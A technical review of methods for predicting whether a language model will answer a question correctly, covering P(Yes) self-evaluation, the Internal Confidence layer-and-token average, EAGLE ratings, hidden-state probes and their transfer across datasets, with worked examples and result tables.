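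On TruthfulQA, all three AUROCs are below 0.5, so a higher P(Yes) tends to go with a wrong answer. This is probably because a model that learns a popular misconception also learns the confidence with which people repeat it. Reversing the scores would rank the answers better, but nobody could know this without labels.

Models can also be overconfident when they give a numerical rating instead of a yes or no. Liu and colleagues asked six models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could answer a question before they answered it. All six were systematically overconfident on both TriviaQA and MMLU. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 on TriviaQA. On MMLU the AUROCs were 0.49 to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

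Models don't say "yes" to everything, either. As a control for their experiments on whether models notice artificial changes to their hidden states, Lederman and Mahowald asked two very large models 20 questions with the answer "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. With their hidden states unchanged, Llama 3.1 405B wrongly said "yes" to one question and Qwen3-235B to two. In one of its mistakes, Qwen said it could remember previous conversations. A model's lean toward "yes" therefore has to be measured on the can-you-answer question itself, because its replies to unrelated yes/no questions may not reveal it.

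Style can also push a score in different directions for different inputs. Singh, Goyal and Sharma used news articles that an earlier group had rewritten, with the fake ones in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and the real ones in the style of tabloids. On the dataset LUN, the most damaging set of rewrites lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 87% to 37%, while its confidence stayed high. For all three models and all three datasets, the worst set brought accuracy below 50%. The rewrites were supposed to keep the same claims, so the change in style alone seems to have caused many articles to be misclassified. A readout for can-you-answer questions could have a similar weakness if, for example, formal phrasing made a question look easier or harder than it is.

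The lean also changes with depth. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that the average P(Yes) rose gradually from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later token positions. In Singh, Goyal and Sharma's experiments on the original articles, the models became overconfident in the upper layers before the final layers lowered their confidence. A correction or cut-off worked out for one layer therefore doesn't carry over to another.

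### Rewording or reversing the question

Chen and colleagues used only one template, so their results can't show how much the wording matters. Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a first word. When Lederman and Mahowald gave Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "A fruit:", "apple" had a probability of 88.5%. With "Name a fruit.", "apple" had only 1.6%, and the token "P", presumably the start of another fruit, had 86%. These prompts aren't about a model's knowledge, and a choice between "Yes" and "No" leaves less room for such large changes.

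A closer parallel comes from the same study's main experiment, in which the researchers inserted a concept into Qwen's hidden states and asked whether it detected one. When the insertion was in the early layers, Qwen claimed detection far less often if the question was longer and presented the exchange as a transcript. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier compared a short question about the model itself with a long one about another model, and took the difference as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after seeing that prompt length could explain much of the difference. Two can-you-answer prompts should likewise have the same length and layout when they are compared.

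Asking the reversed question as well can cancel a constant lean, though it requires a second pass through the network. Suppose the model's real tendency on some question is −0.5, slightly towards "can't answer", and it has a lean of 2.5 towards "Yes". When asked whether it can answer, it has a gap of −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0 and a P(Yes) of 0.88. When asked whether it is *unable* to answer, it has a gap of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 and a P(Yes) of 0.95. The two replies contradict each other, but half the difference between the gaps, (2.0 − 3.0) / 2, recovers the real tendency of −0.5, which corresponds to a P(Yes) of 0.38.

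A related problem is that models tend to pick option A. Singh, Goyal and Sharma address this by randomly deciding for each article whether A stands for real or fake. This keeps the tendency from favouring one class overall, but it still affects each individual score. Running every article in both orders and averaging the scores would remove it there too.

The calculation for reversed questions works only if the model's lean toward one reply is equally strong in both wordings and the model handles "unable" as well as "able", which is worth checking, especially for small models. The calculation also can't correct a mistaken belief. A model that is sure of a popular misconception would reply "Yes" when asked whether it can answer and "No" when asked whether it is unable to, so its two replies would agree and the score would still be too high.

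## Averaging over layers and tokens: the Internal Confidence score

A P(Yes) taken from one hidden state depends on which layer and token the researcher picks. Internal Confidence averages P(Yes) over many layers and tokens, and Chen and colleagues think of it as an ensemble. If the readings make partly different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out in the average. Fewer cancel when the readings are similar, and hidden states in adjacent layers are usually very similar because each layer only adds to the previous layer's output.

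### The formula

Write p(l, n) for the P(Yes) at layer l and token n. Chen and colleagues first average over the layers at each token, using a set of layer weights a(l) that add up to 1:

s(n) = sum over all layers of a(l) × p(l, n)

They then average these results over the tokens, using token weights b(n) that also add up to 1:

Internal Confidence = sum over all tokens of b(n) × s(n)

The score weights each cell of the grid by a(l) × b(n), so averaging over tokens first would give the same result.

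The weights depend on how far a layer or token is from the decision center, the cell where P(Yes) best separates answerable from unanswerable questions. At a distance of d steps, the weight is proportional to exp(−α × d²), where α sets how quickly the weights fall. Chen and colleagues put the center at the last layer and last token and use α = 1 for every model and dataset. The weights along either axis are then:

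| Steps from the center | exp(−d²) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.721 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Here is an example with invented values of P(Yes) for the last three layers and last three tokens:

| | Third-to-last token | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| One layer below | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
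| Two layers below | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the last token, the average over layers is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.84. The averages for the other two tokens are 0.57 and 0.43. Averaging these three values over tokens gives 0.72 × 0.84 + 0.27 × 0.57 + 0.01 × 0.43 = 0.76. A plain average of the nine cells would be 0.57.

### Why the center is in the corner

Chen and colleagues started by measuring the AUROC of every cell separately. For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K validation questions, the best cell was at layer 27 of 32 and the fifth token position they considered, and the AUROC declined gradually with distance from it. The weights are modeled on this decline.

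Finding the best cell requires labeled questions, and Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs none. They had observed that the center tends to be near the last layers and last tokens, so they fixed it in that corner and hoped the neighboring cells would capture some of the benefit of the true center. They acknowledge that the corner isn't optimal. When they used labels to locate the center, it was near the corner for TriviaQA and SciQ but lower in the network for GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

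The model also normally computes its next token from the corner cell, so a leaning towards "Yes" or "No" should be readable there.

### How much of the network the score uses

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the method as one that "leverages self-evaluations across layers and tokens". With α = 1, it mostly uses two layers and two tokens:

| | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
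| Last layer | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| One layer below | 0.07 | 0.19 |

These four cells have 97% of the total weight. In a 32-layer model with a 20-token prompt, the other 636 cells have less than 3% combined, nearly all of it in cells two steps from the corner. The cells outside the last three layers and last three tokens have a combined weight of about 0.02%, so they can't change the score by more than about 0.0002, since P(Yes) is between 0 and 1. Llama's best cell for GSM8K was in layer 27, which is five steps from the end and has a layer weight of about one in a hundred billion.

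The number of tokens that Chen and colleagues read at the end of the prompt hardly matters, as long as they read at least two. With two, the token weights are 0.73 and 0.27, almost the same as before.

A smaller α would make the score draw on more of the network:

| α | Weight of the center along one axis | Locality | Share of the four corner cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 33% |
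| 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 97% |

Locality is Chen and colleagues' measure of how concentrated the weights are. To compute it, multiply the center's weight by 1, the next weight by 1/2, the one after that by 1/4 and so on, and add up the results. A locality of 1 means that only the center counts, and a plain average over 32 layers has a locality of about 0.06. Chen and colleagues give 0.72 as the locality for α = 1, but their formula gives 0.86 when the center is at the end of the axis. (The weight of the center itself happens to be 0.72.)

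So Internal Confidence is best understood as P(Yes) at the last cell, adjusted by P(Yes) at the nearest cells. The adjustment can still change the ranking of questions a lot, because even a heavily weighted cell barely affects the ranking if its P(Yes) is nearly the same for every question.

This example uses two questions and, for simplicity, only the last two layers at the last token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At the last layer, "Yes" scores 6 points higher than "No" for question A and 4 points higher for question B, so P(Yes) is close to 1 for both.

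| | Last layer | Layer below | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Question B | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

B gets the higher score even though A has the higher value at the last layer, which has nearly three times the weight of the layer below. The last layer's two values differ by only 0.016, so the layer below determines the order. In this example, B would still score higher if the layer below had any weight above about 7%.

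### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K, after setting aside 1,000 questions from each for validation. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets, in percent:

| Model | Internal Confidence | Last cell only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 59.8 | 59.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 55.5 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.1 | 60.9 | +6.2 |

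Averaging helps the two larger models a lot. Llama's last cell alone is only modestly better than guessing, and adding its neighbors more than doubles its margin over 50%. This is probably because Llama's P(Yes) at the last cell is close to 1 for most questions, as its calibration errors on harder datasets suggest. If so, much of the ranking depends on the neighbors, as in the example above.

For Phi, averaging makes no difference to the average AUROC. Either Phi's smaller size or its different prompt could explain this. Phi's prompt included three worked examples because Chen and colleagues found that smaller models benefit from them, while the prompts for Llama and Qwen had none. The examples might have improved Phi's last cell enough to leave little for averaging to add.

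The detailed results for Phi also show how the score compares with simpler methods:

| Method (Phi-3 3.8B) | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Average AUROC | Average PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 64.7 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 20.8 |
| Last cell only | 64.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 59.8 | 20.5 |
| Plain average of all cells | 64.1 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 57.4 | 18.8 |
| Predictive entropy | 58.9 | 51.2 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 15.8 |

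The differences between the top two rows are too small to mean much. With about 9,000 test questions, half of them answerable, the standard error of an AUROC near 60 is roughly 0.6 points.

Predictive entropy has the best average performance among the baselines that use token probabilities. These baselines measure how predictable the prompt's words are to the model, without asking it about its abilities. The theory is that a model has learned less about a topic if it assigns a low probability to the question's wording. Chen and colleagues' version of predictive entropy sums the negative log probabilities of all the tokens in the prompt.

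On GSM8K, this baseline beats Internal Confidence by almost 10 points, likely because of question length. Every extra token adds to the sum, so longer problems get higher uncertainty, and longer maths problems tend to need more steps. Perplexity, another baseline, instead averages the same token probabilities over the length of the prompt, and its AUROC on GSM8K is only 53.6. If length is the reason, a problem's word count could be a better predictor of Phi's success at maths than Internal Confidence.

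Qwen does much better on maths. Its AUROC is 71.9 on TriviaQA and 62.6 on SciQ, and its average over the three datasets is 67.1, so its AUROC on GSM8K must be about 67.

Chen and colleagues also plot the distribution of Phi's scores for answerable and unanswerable questions and describe a "clear separation" on all three datasets. The AUROCs don't support this description. The AUROC on GSM8K is 53.9, so the two distributions must overlap almost completely there.

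### Changing the locality

To check whether α = 1 was a good choice, Chen and colleagues varied the locality and measured the AUROC on the validation questions. For Phi, the AUROC rose with locality on every dataset, so less averaging was better. This fits the main results, where the average did no better than the last cell. For Qwen, the AUROC rose with locality up to a point, around 0.8 by one of their estimates, and then levelled off or fell slightly, most visibly on GSM8K.

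For Llama, the AUROC barely changed with locality. That is surprising, because a locality of 1 leaves only the last cell, which did 8.7 points worse than the average in the main results. This may again be because the last cell's scores are all close to 1. In the two-question example, the neighboring cell still determines which question ranks higher at any locality below about 0.96, so the AUROC might drop only when locality is very close to 1.

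The method doesn't require labels for each new model, but Chen and colleagues looked at labeled validation data when they placed the center in the corner and when they judged that α = 1 works well across models. This relies on labels much less than fitting thousands of weights for a probe does, but it is unclear how well the same settings suit models very different from these three.

### Averaging doesn't reliably improve calibration

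Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence achieves lower calibration error "consistently" across models and tasks. Their own table contradicts this for Phi:

| ECE, in percent (Phi-3 3.8B) | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 7.9 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 12.7 |
| Last cell only | 5.4 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Plain average of all cells | 17.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.3 |

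The last cell is better calibrated than Internal Confidence on all three datasets. The plain average is also better calibrated than Internal Confidence on SciQ, as it was for Qwen on TriviaQA.

There is no reason to expect averaging to fix calibration. It can cancel errors that go in different directions, but if all the cells lean towards "Yes", so does their average. Most cells in the plain average are also in lower layers, where "Yes" and "No" may not yet mean anything as a reply. Its typical value therefore has little to do with how often the model is right, and its ECE is low only when that value happens to be close to the model's accuracy. This would explain why, on TriviaQA, the plain average is well calibrated for Qwen but off by 17.0 points for Phi. Anyone who wants to use Internal Confidence as a probability should recalibrate it on labeled questions, whichever model they use.

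### A test by another group

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, used Internal Confidence as a baseline for a method of their own. They tested it on three models and six datasets, including Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) and MATH (competition problems). The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
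|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 71.5 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0 | 69.3 | 60.2 | 53.6 | 63.7 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 56.7 | 54.1 | 75.7 |

All 18 AUROCs are above 50, so Internal Confidence does better than chance on models and datasets that Chen and colleagues didn't use. In 13 of the 18 cases, it also had a higher AUROC than the entropy of the model's answer, even though the entropy can be computed only after the model has answered. But a classifier trained on hidden states from before the answer beat Internal Confidence in 13 of the 18 cases, often by more than 10 points.

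The numbers aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, or five for problems that need step-by-step reasoning, and dropped questions the model got right only some of the time. On most datasets, they kept a question only if at least 80% or at most 20% of the answers were right. This removed 8% to 23% of the questions, probably including many of the hardest to classify, so it should make every method look better.

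It is also unclear exactly what they computed. Their main text describes Internal Confidence as a reading from the last layer and last token, which would be the last cell alone, but their appendix describes the weighted average around that cell. Chen and colleagues found that the two differ by 6 to 9 points for Llama and Qwen.

Wang and colleagues also report how often Internal Confidence correctly classified questions as answerable or not. On MMLU, this was about 50% for all three models, even Llama, whose AUROC was 65.1. Llama's scores ranked the questions somewhat better than chance, but the cut-off probably put nearly all of them on the same side. A cut-off chosen on a few labeled questions would have made better use of the score.

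### EAGLE: averaging a numerical rating

A related method, called EAGLE, also reads several layers, but only after the model has answered. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, show the model the question and its own answer and ask it to rate how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 9. They then compute the score in four steps:

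1. Take the hidden state at the last token in each of the last k layers.
2. Apply the unembedding matrix to each and keep the raw scores, or logits, for the ten digits.
3. Average each digit's logits over the k layers, with equal weights, and turn the ten averages into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Multiply each digit by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected rating.

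If the model gives a probability of 50% to 9, 30% to 7 and 20% to 4, the expected rating is 4.5 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 7.4. Dividing by 9 converts this to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the most probable digit instead would give 9, or complete certainty.

Xiao and colleagues compared EAGLE with four other ways to score a finished answer, including P(True), on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU. Its main benefit is in calibration. The table shows averages over the three datasets, in percent:

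| Model | EAGLE, ECE | P(True), ECE | EAGLE, AUROC | P(True), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 28.8 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.1 | 15.0 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0 | 21.7 | 70.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.2 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 55.0 |

For the two smaller models, EAGLE ranks answers only slightly better than P(True). EAGLE and Internal Confidence predict different things on different sets of labels, and neither group tested the other's method, so the table doesn't show that EAGLE ranks worse, even though some of its AUROCs are lower.

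Xiao and colleagues tested EAGLE by changing one part at a time. The result that seems most relevant to Internal Confidence is that averaging probabilities instead of logits raised the ECE from 1.7 to 63.5 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, and from 3.0 to 84.6 for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K. Internal Confidence also averages probabilities, so this looks like a serious warning about its calibration.

However, an ECE of 84.6 suggests that the digits' probabilities were computed over the entire vocabulary. Qwen's most probable rating had an ECE of only 9.8 on the same dataset, so if Qwen usually rated its answers 9, about 90% of them must have been right. For the ECE to reach 84.6, the averaged scores must then have been close to 0. Computing probabilities over the entire vocabulary would produce such scores, because in layers where the digits aren't yet among the likely next words, all ten would have tiny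 probabilities and the expected rating would be close to 0. Internal Confidence avoids this because it makes P(Yes) and P(No) add up to 1 in every cell before averaging.

Averaging logits instead of probabilities can change how Internal Confidence ranks questions. In the earlier example, "Yes" led "No" at the last layer by 6 points for question A and by 4 for question B. At the layer below, P(Yes) was 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, which correspond to leads of 0.4 and 1.4 points. Averaging the leads with the same weights gives 4.5 for A and 3.3 for B, so A now ranks higher. Logits preserve differences between very confident readings that probabilities compress. Averaging logits should rank questions better if those differences reflect what the model knows, and worse if they are mostly noise. Comparing the two methods on Chen and colleagues' data would need no extra passes through the network.

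Xiao and colleagues also tried every range of consecutive layers on GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The best results came from the last few layers, and ranges that started or ended earlier added little. This supports Chen and colleagues' choice to concentrate on the end of the network, at least when the model is judging a finished answer.

The wording of the rating prompt mattered more on trivia than on maths. When Xiao and colleagues removed the explanation of what 0, 5 and 9 mean, the ECE for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA rose from 1.7 to 4.4. When they instead asked the model to explain itself before giving a rating, it rose to 13.6. On GSM8K, both changes lowered the ECE slightly, from 7.6 to 6.6 and 5.8 respectively.

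A finer rating scale also helped. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 68.3 with a scale from 0 to 9, 64.7 with a scale from 0 to 4, and 61.0 with a choice between 0 and 1, which is close to a yes/no question. If the same holds before the model has answered, asking it for a rating instead of a "Yes" or "No" could improve Internal Confidence. However, this experiment covers just one model and one dataset.

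## Training a readout instead of prompting one

Internal Confidence takes its weights from the "Yes" and "No" rows of the unembedding matrix. A researcher who has labeled questions can instead fit new weights by training a probe. The probe doesn't need the can-you-answer prompt, because it can be applied to the model's hidden state after the question alone.

### The difference of means

The simplest trained readout needs only two averages. Take the hidden states, all from the same layer and token position, and average those of the questions the model got right. Do the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

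w = average of right − average of wrong

To score a new question with hidden state h, subtract the point m halfway between the two averages, multiply each number by the matching number in w, add up the products, and divide by the length of w:

score = (h − m) · w / length of w

The score is positive if h is closer to the "right" average and negative if it is closer to the "wrong" one.

Here is an invented example in which each hidden state has only two numbers:

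| Question | Hidden state | Model's answer | Score | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | right | −1 | 2 |
| B | (4, 2) | right | 1 | 2 |
| C | (6, 4) | right | 3 | 2 |
| D | (0, 0) | wrong | −3 | 0 |
| E | (1, 1) | wrong | −2 | 0 |
| F | (5, 5) | wrong | 2 | 0 |

The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so w is (2, 0) and m is (3, 2). The score is therefore the first number minus 3, and a new question at (5, 3) would score 2. The right answer scores higher than the wrong one in seven of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.78. The two errors come from question F, which scores higher than A and B.

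The last column orders all nine pairs correctly. In both groups the hidden states spread out along a diagonal, perhaps because of the questions' topics, and this spread is unrelated to whether the model is right. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels it. The difference of means can't account for the spread because it is calculated only from the averages.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression looks at every question separately. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

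P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the observed labels are as probable as possible. In the example, it would move towards weights of 1 and −1, which are at a 45-degree angle to the difference of means.

Logistic regression can fit noise. With 160 training questions and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, some set of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or shorten the hidden states before fitting. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, does both, reducing each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to the 16 combinations that vary most between questions.

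How much the choice of method matters depends on the data. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model read a question with a supplied answer, and the probe judged whether the answer was right. On TruthfulQA, the plain difference of means had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91. When the labels were first used to reduce each hidden state to between two and eight numbers, classifying by distance to the two averages scored within 0.02 of logistic regression. On Qwen2-7B, the two methods were nearly equal with up to 100 labels, and the averages were slightly ahead with 400 (0.907 against 0.894).

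Kazei found that the two methods disagreed when used to distinguish questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B would refuse from those it would answer wrongly. The difference of means and the logistic direction were 63 degrees apart, for the same reason as in the example: the wrong answers were spread out along a slanted axis, and the difference of means partly followed that axis, picking up the questions' topics and how recent their subjects were. With a hundred labels or so, the difference of means is a sensible first choice, but fitting both and comparing them on held-out questions takes almost no extra effort.

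### Six models trained on trivia

The largest test of the difference of means on questions alone comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. They used six open models and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which contained three worked examples and the question. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model, and trained on other TriviaQA questions. They then tested the same direction, without refitting it, on trivia and on five other datasets:

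- Notable People asks for a birth year.
- Cities asks which country a city is in.
- Medals asks which country won a given Olympic event.
- Math operations has short sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?"
- GSM8K has the word problems described earlier.

They compared the direction with two other methods. One was a classifier that never saw the model's hidden states. It received an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model, and learned which questions the tested model got right. The other was spoken confidence, for which the model stated a percentage. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

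| Tested on | Direction | Question embedding | Spoken confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Notable People | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 |
| Cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Math operations | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.623 |
| Medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 |

Stated confidence usually works better than it does for Llama 3.1 8B. That model's AUROCs are close to 0.5, as they would be if it stated nearly the same percentage every time. The paper lists it without the "Instruct" that appears in the name of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it may be a version that wasn't trained to follow instructions. The larger model's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.694 on Cities and 0.913 on Math operations, where the direction had only 0.835.

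On TriviaQA itself, the question embedding beat the direction for all six models when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replaced its logistic regression with boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of classifier. Its AUROCs were 0.834 to 0.898, against 0.734 to 0.826 for the direction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the trees can fit patterns that a difference of means can't, but it shows that a high AUROC on TriviaQA doesn't require access to the model's hidden states.

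The order reversed on datasets other than trivia. On the four besides GSM8K, the direction beat both the embedding (with logistic regression) and spoken confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the boosted trees, which had done best on trivia, fell from 0.896 there to 0.560 on Notable People. They had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question the model gets right, which helped little with questions about birth years.

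The direction worked well when trained on only 160 labeled questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer questions than smaller ones.

### The failure on GSM8K

On GSM8K, the direction's AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models. Using more trivia questions didn't help, and choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the range only to 0.548–0.678.

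Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness in different directions. But the same trivia-trained direction had AUROCs of 0.782 to 0.858 on Math operations, which counts against their explanation. A more likely obstacle is that GSM8K problems take several steps. A model can retrieve "7" for "5 plus 2" much as it retrieves a capital city, but the outcome of a long calculation may depend on mistakes it hasn't made yet.

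The hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, against 50% for directions trained on trivia. These figures apparently give right and wrong answers equal weight, since always predicting "wrong" would otherwise score above 50%. Probes can also transfer from one kind of maths to another. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small neural network that reads the hidden states during reasoning transferred well from GSM8K to the much harder OlympiadBench, and vice versa. That network has access to part of the calculation, so its task is easier than predicting success from the question alone.

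A direction can also rank the questions in a new dataset well even when its old cut-off no longer works. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on Cities. But with the cut-off from TriviaQA, it classified only 50.0% of the questions correctly, no better than chance, while a direction and cut-off fitted on Cities classified 77.4% correctly. The Cities questions probably all fell on one side of the old cut-off. Anyone using a probe on a new dataset needs at least a few labels from it to set a new cut-off.

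### Where "I don't know" answers lie

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions were at the low end of the direction, generally below those the model tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also measures confidence.

The individual scores fit this reading. For Mistral 7B, the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin were among the highest-scoring right answers. A. A. Milne's birth year was among the highest-scoring wrong answers. The model gave 1892 instead of 1882, a near miss that gets the same label as a wild guess.

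However, part of the pattern may come from the training. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, so these questions pulled the "wrong" average towards themselves. A coming refusal is also easy to detect from the last hidden state. When Kazei passed Qwen3-1.7B's refusal direction through the unembedding matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", which is how the model begins most refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023..."). A probe can use this signal without any information about whether an attempted answer would be right. When Kazei left refusals out of the test for Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept about 83% of its advantage over a classifier that saw only the question, so refusals explained little of that model's result.

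### Transfer between other datasets

A readout trained on one dataset often works only on that dataset. Most of the directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on their smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to one another. The exceptions were the Cities and Notable People directions, which resembled each other and the trivia direction. The researchers think trivia works best for training because it is so varied that no single topic or format predicts success across the whole dataset.

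Cho and colleagues' results support this. Their probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across three other datasets, though probes trained on each of those datasets did well on it. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the AUROCs for the five instruction-tuned models to between 0.73 and 0.91, with Mistral-7B rising from 0.394 to 0.806. Three small GPT-2 models hardly improved, which could be because of their size or because they were the only models without instruction tuning.

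Other studies range from modest losses to complete failure:

- In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on TriviaQA did 5 to 16 percentage points worse on conversational questions and on questions about less famous subjects than probes trained on those datasets. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, a relative of AUROC.
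- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that read selected individual neurons. Moving to a new domain cost each of five models at least 0.16 in AUROC. Classifiers trained on code had an average AUROC of 0.507 elsewhere.
- Kazei moved probes between TriviaQA, PopQA and a new set of questions called ConfabQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, they kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, most of the advantage disappeared.

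Kazei suggests that Llama's training could be responsible. Its developers generated refusals for questions that the model confidently answered wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 7B's trivia direction transferred very well to Cities, with an AUROC of 0.842.

### Scoring an answer instead of a question

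A difference of means can also judge finished answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state after the wrong options from the hidden state after the correct one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state was furthest along this direction.

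Subtracting the hidden state for an empty answer gave a direction that mostly captured whether an answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge's four-option science questions was 27.6%. Subtracting the hidden states for wrong options instead raised accuracy to 66.5%.

The paper's main claim was that hidden states contain much more information about correctness than the model's output. An apparently newer version covers 12 models instead of five and is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the large gains in the earlier version should not be taken as current.

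The two versions also compare the direction with different baselines, which probably explains much of the reversal. The earlier version used what *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. The researcher puts each option after the question separately, so the model never has the alternatives in its prompt, and selects the option whose wording the model gives the highest probability. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the model answers with a letter. A direction that scores better than cloze scoring may only have recovered the answer the model would have given if the prompt had listed the options.

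Some findings of the earlier version don't depend on this baseline. A logistic probe trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 percentage points of the difference of means. Directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to each other in most models, which is consistent with the poor transfer elsewhere. The method also failed on free-form answers. Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five answers a model had generated to each TriviaQA question, and 35.3% of the choices were correct, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding.

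### Knowledge the model doesn't express

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful evidence that hidden states can contain more knowledge than the output reveals. The paper pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For external knowledge, the scores are based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or P(True). For internal knowledge, they come from a logistic probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

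One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them put the right answer higher in only three pairs, because "BMW" came first and "Volvo Buses" last. P(True) ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

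Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so the probe couldn't simply have learned the facts itself. On average, internal knowledge was 40% higher than the best external measure. The gap varied greatly between models:

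| Model | Internal knowledge above external |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B (200 samples) | 12.5% |

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. Some of these cases could be luck, depending on how many different wrong answers the model produced. With a hundred wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first about 1% of the time.

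The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but a real system cannot do that.

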